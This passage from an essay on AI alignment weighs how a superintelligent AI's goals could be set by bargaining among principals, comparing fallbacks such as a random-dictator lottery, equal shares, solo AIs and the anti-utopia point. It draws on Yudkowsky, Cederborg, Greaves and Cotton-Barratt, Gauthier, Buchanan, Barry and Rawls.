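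The argument still depends on hostile wishes surviving the extrapolation in CEV. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Perhaps most fanatics would change their minds if they knew more. But some might still believe that heretics deserve to suffer after hearing every argument, and the lottery can give even a few such people a great deal of power.

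### Admitting only Pareto improvements

Cederborg raised the same objection to davidad's proposal. davidad replied that his random dictator could only choose among outcomes that left everyone at least as well off as they would be without superintelligence, which would rule out hurting heretics.

This removes most of the fanatics' leverage in Yudkowsky's example. Suppose the world without superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone, and the fanatics also prefer the others' heaven to that world. The worst a hostile winner could then do to the others is leave them at 0, so the others would expect at least 0.99 from the lottery and would give up at most 1 percent of heaven to avoid it.

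However, Cederborg replies in the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems* that a fanatic who prefers no superintelligence to one that spares heretics can still veto heaven.

The designer could avoid the veto by leaving some people out of the test, but then the rule wouldn't protect those people. Suppose only two people's judgments count. Bob wants heretics to suffer and thinks half of humanity are heretics, while an altruist wants the average life to be as good as possible. If everyone's life is worth 10 without superintelligence, both could approve a plan that raises half of all lives to 100 and lowers the heretics' lives to −75. The average would rise to 12.5. A worse starting point would let the altruist accept more suffering in exchange for the same gains.

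Limiting the dictator to Pareto improvements is still much better than the unrestricted lottery. The worst outcome becomes a world without superintelligence rather than a hell created on purpose, although hostile people can still demand concessions in return for their consent.

### Dropping the lottery

A simpler fix is to tell the delegates how the parliament actually decides. The 1 percent would then have no leverage, because everyone would know that their votes for hell couldn't win.

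But any group with 51 percent of the votes could do whatever it wanted to the rest, which is what Bostrom's lottery was supposed to prevent. In the river example, the 60 upstream delegates would go back to voting for Power. A majority that hated the minority could also hurt it without having to bargain. Whether this is safer than the lottery depends on whether a small group of committed fanatics is more likely than a hostile majority. Among eight billion people, such a group seems close to certain.

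A majority can also do great harm without hating anyone. Yudkowsky imagines that 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves. He suggests a check by the people who contributed to building the AI:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes add up to, and then asks whether the contributors' extrapolated wishes would approve the result.
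2. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would act alone, with no concern for others, if they had unchecked power.
3. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely and its builders think again.

The contributors can only approve or reject each result. They judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without comparing it with what would happen next. This veto could probably stop a hell that a small minority had extorted from everyone else, since most contributors would be among its victims. The second attempt would also exclude many fanatics. It might not exclude someone who believes that punishment is good for a heretic's soul, because such a person cares about the heretic in a way. The contributors would also have a veto over the future that nobody else had.

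### Ignoring preferences that a person rejects

Cederborg's own remedy changes which preferences the AI counts. A preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, would count only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone the AI represents. A fanatic's preference that Steve be tortured fails both tests, so the fanatic's delegate would have no reason to vote for torture, and Steve's delegate would not have to make concessions to prevent it.

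Unlike Kosoy's first round of bargaining, Cederborg's rule would keep kind wishes about other people, such as a mother's wish for her son to be happy. It would also keep a stranger's wish that Steve get a better doctor, even if Steve has never thought about it.

The difficult cases involve the meaning of "about Steve" and "well-being". A woman who wants the AI to keep her attacker away from her has a preference about him that he would reject, and the rule would exclude it unless it counts as concern for his well-being. Someone who wants heretics punished to save their souls might insist that this is the deepest possible concern for their well-being. Cederborg accepts that many cases would be borderline and that some of the decisions about them would be arbitrary. He considers this kind of influence over hostile preferences necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

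The rule may also allow the lesser punishment in Cederborg's thought experiment. It protects the people the AI represents, but the tortured minds in that example don't exist yet. A fanatic could want to create new heretics and punish them for their own sins, without wanting anything in particular for Steve. Steve would be horrified, so his delegate would again have reason to fear the lottery. Preventing this would require protecting every mind the AI might create, no matter who wanted it created.

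Cederborg concludes more broadly that any AI that does what a large group wants is, on average, worse than extinction for an ordinary member of that group. The thought experiment doesn't establish this, because it only shows what can happen when the fallback in bargaining is a lottery for unlimited power. Davidad's version shows that a different fallback can rule out the worst outcomes. Cederborg would answer that hostile people still gain influence in that version. This is true, but having to make concessions to get someone's consent is far less bad than 10¹⁵ years of torture.

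### Other fallbacks with the same flaw

A fallback gives hostile people this kind of power if it lets them use a powerful AI against others, and equal shares can do this too. If the 1 percent could spend their share on hurting people who had no defense, and the harm grew in proportion to the resources, everyone else would get 0.99 of heaven and 0.01 of hell. That adds up to −0.01, the same as in the lottery. Equal shares are safer only if people can protect themselves or the rules forbid attacks, and the dispute over ELYSIUM suggests that such rules are hard to write.

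A fallback to solo AIs has the same flaw, but a hostile principal's leverage then depends on its strength instead of its numbers. A fanatic with no chips or engineers could not threaten anyone, but a fanatical government close to winning the race would be far more dangerous than fanatics who make up 1 percent of voters. Other principals' AIs might stop an attack while the race was still close. If the fanatics won outright, their victims would be as helpless as under a random dictator.

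The anti-utopia point gives each party its worst available outcome. If an engineered hell is one of the options, that hell is certain under this fallback instead of having a 1 percent chance.

If the fallback is the world before the AI or history without AI, nobody gets a superintelligent AI to torture others with. Cruel people can do only what they could already do, which may be terrible but has limits. If the fallback is extinction, nobody is left to torture. Under all three fallbacks, people can refuse any agreement under which they would be tortured, though hostile people can still hold out by refusing outcomes in which their enemies flourish.

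## Whether any fallback is neutral

Every fallback discussed so far helps some principals at the expense of others. Existing holdings favor people who own a lot, solo AIs favor states with chips and engineers, and a lottery for sole control favors anyone the others would dread seeing win. A designer who doesn't want to take sides might look for a neutral fallback, but a fallback can be neutral in one sense and not in another. Five tests distinguish the main senses.

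- A fallback passes the names test if swapping two principals' names swaps their fallbacks and changes nothing else.
- It passes the power test if a principal can't improve its fallback by having more soldiers, money or chips, or by having wronged somebody in the past.
- It passes the scale test if it stands for the same outcome after someone rewrites a principal's utilities with a different zero or unit.
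- It passes the menu test if adding an option that no principal would choose leaves it where it was.
- It passes the premises test if people with very different moral views could all accept the reasons for it.

The names test is easy to pass. Even a rule that gives the strongest principal 90 percent of everything passes, because it doesn't name anyone. The test does exclude a clause under which one named company keeps the AI if the talks fail.

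To pass the scale test, A's fallback must change from dA to 2dA + 5 if A's utilities change from u to 2u + 5. Any fallback that describes an actual outcome passes, because rescaling utilities doesn't change the outcome. A fallback that gives everyone a utility of zero fails, since zero might mean a spoiled holiday on A's scale and death on B's.

| Fallback | Names | Power | Scale | Menu | Contested premise it needs |
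|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World before the AI | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | People have a right to what they held on the chosen date |
| History without AI | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | They also have a right to what those holdings would have become |
| Extinction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Whoever minds extinction least may ask for the most |
| Solo AIs, in equilibrium | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Strength may shape the AI's goals |
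| Equal shares | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Nobody has a better claim to resources than anyone else |
| Equal chance of sole control | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, except for ties | An equal chance of total power is a fair start |
| Anti-utopia point | Pass | Partly | Pass | Fail | Gains should count from the worst that could happen to each party |
| The same number for everyone | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | One person's zero can match another's |

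No fallback passes the premises test. Extinction and equal shares pass the other four, but they lead to different agreements. In the two-resource example, the Nash solution gives A 80 points under extinction and 75 under equal shares. Two designers could each use the same four tests to call their own fallback neutral and still disagree about who should get what.

A fallback can also be unacceptable even if it passes four tests. If the fallback is extinction, one person who would rather humanity ended can veto every future with people in it.

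Some of the fallbacks that pass a test also need qualifying. If a conqueror once killed half of a people, the survivors get half as many equal shares or lottery tickets as their people otherwise would have. If the principals choose their solo AIs as threats, the solo-AI fallback fails the menu test too, because an attack that nobody would carry out still changes it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the random-dictator lottery has no definite value as a fallback when a party is indifferent between two favorite options that others rank differently. For example, a hermit who won sole control might not care whether everyone else lived well or badly. Someone would have to decide what the hermit would choose, and that decision could change how much the fallback is worth to everyone else.

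### Existing holdings and the law

An argument from *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, casts doubt on whether the world before the AI is a neutral fallback. It can seem neutral because nobody takes anything from anyone and the principals simply add to what they have. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to a sixty-hour week. On Sunstein's reading, the judges treated the terms that bakers and employers would reach without the law as natural, and the law itself as interference on behalf of one side. But those terms already depended on law, because the state had decided who owned the bakery, enforced the contracts, and would remove trespassers.

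The same court took a different view in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple trees. The court upheld the order and reasoned that doing nothing would also have been a choice, because it would have let the disease damage the orchards.

A case from *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* shows how a legal rule can set the fallback. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbors agree to a late party on New Year's Eve, so the paper argues that an exception is justified. Suppose there is only one neighbor, the party is worth 60 points to the host, the neighbor loses sleep worth 20 points, and the two can pay each other. With the ban, the fallback is silence, worth 0 to both. The party adds 40 points in total, so an even split of the gains leaves each of them with 20. Without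 the ban, the fallback is the party, worth 60 to the host and −20 to the neighbor, and they have nothing to negotiate. The party goes ahead either way, but the neighbor ends up 40 points better off with the ban.

A designer who leaves the dams under their present engineers makes the same kind of choice. Earlier treaties, court rulings and wars determined which state employs those engineers and how much water each state gets. Sunstein's argument implies that the designer has to defend keeping this arrangement, just as they would have to defend replacing it with equal shares. The arrangement could still be a good fallback, since people have built farms and towns around it.

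### A fallback taken from the options alone

Instead of relying on history, a designer could try to calculate the fallback from the options the AI has. The anti-utopia point that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define works this way. If A is the set of options, each party i gets

dᵢ = the lowest value of uᵢ(a) for any option a in A.

This fallback needs no forecast, and nobody has to decide who owned what on which date.

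Suppose the river AI can pursue only Power, which the upstream state prefers, or Harvest, which the downstream state prefers, or choose between them by lottery. Each state values its best outcome at 1, and both its worst outcome and the fallback at 0. If Power has probability q, the upstream state gets q and the downstream state gets 1 − q. The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half, so the Nash solution is an even lottery. Giving each state an equal chance of sole control would produce the same result.

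Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for unequal weights as well. If the upstream view has weight *w* and the downstream view has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted Nash product is largest at q = *w*. Each side then gets its favorite with a probability equal to its weight, as it would under a random dictator. A designer who rejected the lottery as a fallback could therefore end up with it as the agreement. If the menu also includes the mixed goal, which allows a better compromise, the result no longer has to match the lottery.

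The anti-utopia point is much less neutral when one of the options is terrible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant program and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do. One of his four applications is for migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals.

| Application | Value if all sentient creatures matter | Value if only humans matter |
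|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide among the first three as if nobody had submitted the fourth. Suppose he gives the two views equal weight. Without the rat research, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0). Eradicating the disease has a product of 5 × 9 = 45, cash and leaflets each have a product of 0, and no lottery exceeds 45. With the rat research on the list, the point drops to (−50, 0). Cash now has a product of 60 × 10 = 600, and eradicating the disease has 65 × 9 = 585, so the Nash solution switches to cash. The result is 5 points worse on the view that rats matter, because someone proposed an experiment that is terrible on that same view and that Abdullah would never fund.

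A menu for a powerful AI would contain an enormous number of such options. The principals with the most extreme worst outcomes would have the lowest fallbacks. A state's strength would matter too, since good shelters and a strong army might make its worst outcome milder.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by using each party's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier instead of its worst outcome overall. The rat experiment isn't on the frontier, because funding the disease program would be better according to both views. The fallback therefore stays at (10, 0).

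The repaired version passes the menu test, but a principal can still gain by having a favorite option that badly harms another principal. Suppose the river AI could also drain the lower valley, which is worth 1.05 to the upstream state, slightly more than Power, and −8 to the downstream state. Draining is on the frontier because no other option is as good for the upstream state. The fallback therefore moves from (0, 0) to (0, −8), and the Nash agreement moves from the mixed goal to Power, which lowers the downstream state's utility from 0.7 to 0. The agreement would be the same if the fallback were an equal chance of sole control.

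Someone also has to decide which options are on the menu. As with Jenny's two yes-or-no decisions, the Nash solution can depend on how choices are grouped, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that no grouping is privileged. Whoever lists the AI's options therefore influences the fallback, even if they never mention it.

### Removing gains from force

Another approach starts with what the principals would have without an agreement and then removes whatever they got by force. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier imagines self-interested people who know who they are and what advantages they have. Before they bargain, they must accept a limit on what they can bring to the bargain, which Gauthier calls the Lockean proviso. Nobody may make others worse off, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. "Worse off" here means worse off than they would have been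 without any interaction, roughly as if the others didn't exist.

On the river, the proviso would forbid some of the upstream state's advantages and allow others. Suppose each state would have 40 points if it had the river to itself. The upstream state diverts water to its own fields, which costs the downstream state 15 points. It also raids the downstream state's barns, which brings it 10 points and costs its neighbor another 15. With 100 points to divide on a straight frontier, the starting point makes a large difference:

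| Starting point | Fallback (upstream, downstream) | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion and raids both continue | 50, 10 | 70–30 |
| Raids stop, but diversion continues | 40, 25 | 57.5–42.5 |
| Each as if the other didn't exist | 40, 40 | 50–50 |

The proviso rules out the raids, because the upstream state couldn't rob its neighbor if it had no neighbor. It probably allows the diversion, because the upstream state would water its fields even if nobody lived downstream, and stopping would leave it worse off than it would have been alone. The proviso therefore leads to the middle row, which removes the gains from robbery but keeps the advantage of living upstream.

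The economist James Buchanan would start from the first row. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he describes people who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing them and defending them, until nobody can do better by changing the mix. He calls the result the natural distribution. Everyone could gain by disarming, because weapons and guards are expensive, but nobody would accept terms that left them worse off than they are under this distribution. He acknowledges that if the parties are very unequal, the peace might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong for a little more than subsistence.

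Ken Binmore, one of the economists behind the research on outside options, also doesn't adjust the starting point to undo the effects of past force. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats a society's rules as an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by abandoning alone. Reform has to start from the society's current equilibrium, however it arose, and end at another one. Binmore doesn't believe in natural rights that exist before any agreement, so he sees no need for a proviso to protect them.

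Gauthier answers Buchanan with a story about masters and slaves. The masters notice that whips and guards are expensive, so they offer to free the slaves in return for voluntary service. Once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only in order to escape the beatings. Gauthier concludes that people won't willingly keep a bargain that preserves the results of coercion. This objection is good when the parties have to keep the agreement themselves, but weaker for a shared AI that can enforce its own goals. If the masters gave the AI their preferred goals and then put away the whips, the former slaves might be unable to stop serving.

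The political philosopher Brian Barry criticizes both kinds of starting point in *Theories of Justice* (1989). One of his main examples, from a 1954 lecture by Richard Braithwaite, involves two musicians who want to practice at the same hour in neighboring rooms with a thin wall. Matthew, who plays the trumpet, would rather have both of them play at once than neither. Luke, who plays the piano, would rather have silence. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew about three evenings in five, because he would mind the noise less if they couldn't agree. Barry sees no reason to call this fair. Bargaining from such a fallback might end a conflict, but the terms favor whoever can better tolerate the conflict.

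Barry thinks Gauthier's compromise is unstable. If people keep agreements only for their own advantage, they will compare the deal with what they could get without it, including by raiding. In the river example, a purely self-interested upstream state has no reason to treat its 50 points as 40. If it ignores what it gained by force because counting those gains would be unfair, it already cares about fairness, and it then needs a reason to keep counting its wealth and its position upstream. Barry would set aside bargaining strength and judge terms by whether everyone affected could reasonably accept them.

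Buchanan's starting point better predicts what principals will sign if they could really fight or leave, but it is harder to defend as a basis for lasting goals. A truce between two armies can change when their strength changes, but an AI that keeps its original goals would preserve one moment's balance of power even after the armies were gone. Gauthier's proviso would leave out some of that power, but the principals would have to agree on what each state would be like without the other. Two states that have traded for centuries owe much of their technology to each other, so they would argue over how their history would have gone without that trade.

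### Bargaining power in moral judgment

A recent debate in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* concerns how far bargaining power shapes people's sense of right and wrong. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that moral judgments approximate the agreements people would reach by bargaining. Because real negotiation takes time, people usually simulate it or apply a rule from an earlier agreement.

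On this view, the fallback affects moral judgment as it affects a wage negotiation. A worker who can't easily find another job gets a worse offer, and Levine and colleagues suggest that people may feel weaker obligations towards those who have fewer alternatives. Three experiments with a total of 1,616 participants support part of this. The scenarios involved two people, one of whom could do an unpleasant task that would benefit both. Participants thought it less acceptable for the person with worse outside options to refuse the task or to ask the other person to do it. The effect seemed to depend only on whose options were worse, not on how much worse they were.

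An AI that learned fairness from judgments like these could learn to favor the powerful, even if its designers never chose a fallback. But bargaining power can't easily explain some of people's moral beliefs. Levine and colleagues mention the widespread belief that people with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights, and the strong duties parents feel to infants, who have hardly any bargaining power. They accept that their theory doesn't cover some duties of this kind.

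Several commentators argue that the theory needs more than bargaining. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that strategic self-interest can't explain moral judgments when the parties are unequal, and that the model must include standards of fairness. Gabriel and Franklin would base a version for AI on impartial deliberation, as they explain in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*. Levine and colleagues revise the theory and clarify its limits in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), their response to the commentaries. If bargainers must first satisfy a standard of fairness, however, that standard provides much of the fairness that a neutral fallback was supposed to provide.

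*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* describes its starting point in two ways. It says everyone should do better than their best outside option, provided the agreement involves no deception, manipulation or coercion, but its formula measures gains from a "non-cooperative baseline". In the river case, that baseline could include raids, which would give a 70–30 deal. If ruling out coercion also excludes raids from the fallback, the deal is 57.5–42.5.

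The paper's experiments avoid this difficulty because existing rules make the starting point clear. They include 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to follow a rule or break it. Breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved in half of the cases and only the rule-breaker in the other half. Models that simulated a negotiation matched the researchers' own answers almost perfectly. In one case, the agent needs a protected file on a shared drive but can't reach its owner, a research collaborator. The natural starting point is that the file stays closed, and nobody disputes who owns it. Principals who share an AI may disagree about who has a right to the computers, the training data and the model itself, so they may not be able to settle the fallback by checking who owns what.

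The paper's formula also fails the scale test, although the fallback isn't the cause. To decide how carefully an AI should reason, it subtracts a penalty for reasoning from the expected Nash product. Suppose a simple rule gives a product of 20 with a penalty of 1, and a simulated negotiation gives a product of 24 with a penalty of 8. The rule scores higher, 19 to 16. Doubling one party's utilities doesn't change what either party wants, but it doubles both products and leaves the penalties the same, so the negotiation now scores higher, 40 to 39.

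Courts also have to decide how to treat unequal bargaining power, for example when a tenant signs a lease because every other landlord has refused. In *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, Stone argues that the sources of inequality that should matter in law depend on one's theory of contract. A designer who wanted to remove only the unfair parts of a principal's bargaining power would need a similar theory about AI to identify them.

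### Letting the principals choose the fallback

The principals could choose the fallback themselves instead of having a designer impose one, but they would know how each choice affects the final deal. On the straight frontier worth 100 points, A gets 80 if the fallback is solo AIs worth 70 to A and 10 to B, and 50 if it is equal shares, so a dispute over which fallback to use is still a dispute over those 30 points.

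Talks about the fallback can also fail, so they need a fallback of their own. If A and B use the Nash solution in both rounds, the result depends on what would happen if the first round failed:

| If talks about the fallback fail | Fallback they choose | Final deal (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds a solo AI | Solo AIs | 80–20 |
| Each gets an equal share | Equal shares | 50–50 |
| Everyone dies | Equal shares | 50–50 |

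The first two rows follow from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a general condition Nash used to derive his solution. Under this condition, removing options doesn't change the solution as long as the solution itself is still available. Talks about the fallback leave fewer final deals to choose from than talks about the AI's goals. But if solo AIs are one of the candidates, the 80–20 deal is still available, and it remains the Nash solution when failed talks lead to solo AIs. The principals could hold a third round about how to settle the second, but that round would also need a fallback, so extra rounds only move the dispute to an earlier stage.

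Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this condition is disputable because a party might ask for less once its best option is unavailable. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which doesn't satisfy the condition, gives a slightly different result. If failure means solo AIs, A's highest possible share in the first round falls from 90 to 80, because neither candidate fallback gives A more than that. The principals would then choose a lottery between the two fallbacks that is worth about 77 to A. B would gain 3 points by insisting on a separate round, which gives the principals another reason to argue about procedure.

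They could also split the difference between their proposals. A final deal halfway between 80–20 and 50–50 would give A 65 points. But this rule would give each side a reason to start with a more extreme proposal. If A proposed a fallback that led to 100–0, the midpoint would move to 75–25.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that stakeholders agree on separate standards for many AI systems with different roles, instead of one set of goals for a single powerful system. This should lower the stakes, because a state that does badly in the agreement about dams might do better in the one about hospitals. Each agreement would still need a fallback, as would any talks about which systems to include.

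If the principals can't agree on anything, states that can build their own AIs will probably do so, and people without chips or armies will have to live with the result. The regress then ends at a fallback that is predicted rather than stipulated, as Buchanan's account would suggest. That fallback fails the power test, because a principal that expects to do well when every round of talks fails can reject any other fallback that gives it less.

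### Choosing without knowing one's position

Ignorance might stop the regress. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or values. If A and B didn't know which of them was which, A wouldn't know that it had more engineers and couldn't favor solo AIs for that reason. Both would have the same information and the same reasons, so in effect only one person would be choosing.

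That person still has to decide how much risk to take. The Nash agreements from the two-resource example make the problem clear:

| Fallback | Agreement (A, B) | Average | Lower result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 80, 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Solo AIs | 83.3, 50 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Equal shares | 75, 62.5 | 68.8 | 62.5 |

Someone who thought they were equally likely to be A or B and wanted the highest average would choose extinction as the fallback, or one of the worlds without AI that lead to the same agreement. Someone who cared most about the worse position would choose equal shares. The economist John Harsanyi argued for the average, while Rawls gave priority to the worst off. On a straight frontier the average is 50 whatever the fallback, so someone who looked only at averages would have no reason to prefer one fallback to another.

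These calculations also assume that one of A's points is worth the same as one of B's. Solo AIs would have the highest average if each of A's points counted for more than three of B's, and equal shares would if each counted for less than half of one of B's. Bargaining with the Nash solution was attractive partly because it avoided this comparison, but choosing behind the veil requires it.

The veil also makes the fallback hard to justify. A person who can choose a fallback without knowing their position could choose the AI's goals in the same way, which would leave nothing for bargaining to decide. Someone who wanted the best average would pick the deal worth (80, 60). Someone concerned about the worse position would pick (66.7, 66.7), which is better for that position than any agreement in the table.

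Binmore's bargainers also don't know which role they will have, but they measure gains from their society's current equilibrium. They decide behind the veil how to share those gains, but the starting point still comes from the existing balance of power.

The designer also has to decide who the chooser behind the veil might turn out to be. If one state has 90 million people and another has 10 million, the chooser could have an equal chance of being either state, or a 90 percent chance of being a citizen of the larger one. Including animals or future people would change the odds again. Levine and colleagues consider it difficult to say who belongs in a bargain, and leave the veil's role in moral psychology to future research.

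Real principals have never been behind a veil of ignorance, so a strong one can ask why it should obey a choice it didn't make. Gauthier answers a similar question about his hypothetical bargain by arguing that following its terms brings a society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This may persuade someone who already values voluntary association, but a self-interested state with a large lead could find this ideal attractive and still build its own AI.

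Principals can sometimes choose a fallback before they know whom it will favor. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may accept equal treatment as a general rule because the rule covers many situations, and nobody knows in which of them they will have the advantage. Suppose two states are about to start AI programs, and each has an even chance of ending up ahead. With solo AIs as the fallback, each expects a final deal worth either 80 or 20, which averages 50. Equal shares would give each state 50 for certain, so a state that dislikes risk would agree to them before the race begins.

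Once a state gains a lead in AI, it will want to reopen an early agreement on equal shares, so the agreement would need some way to bind it. Levine and colleagues describe a similar case in which two coworkers both want a vacant office. The one who would lose under a seniority rule may prefer to negotiate if they think they have more leverage.

Even then, the agreement would be neutral only about what the states didn't know when they signed it. They would still know which of them was larger, richer and upstream, even if they didn't know whose AI would turn out better.
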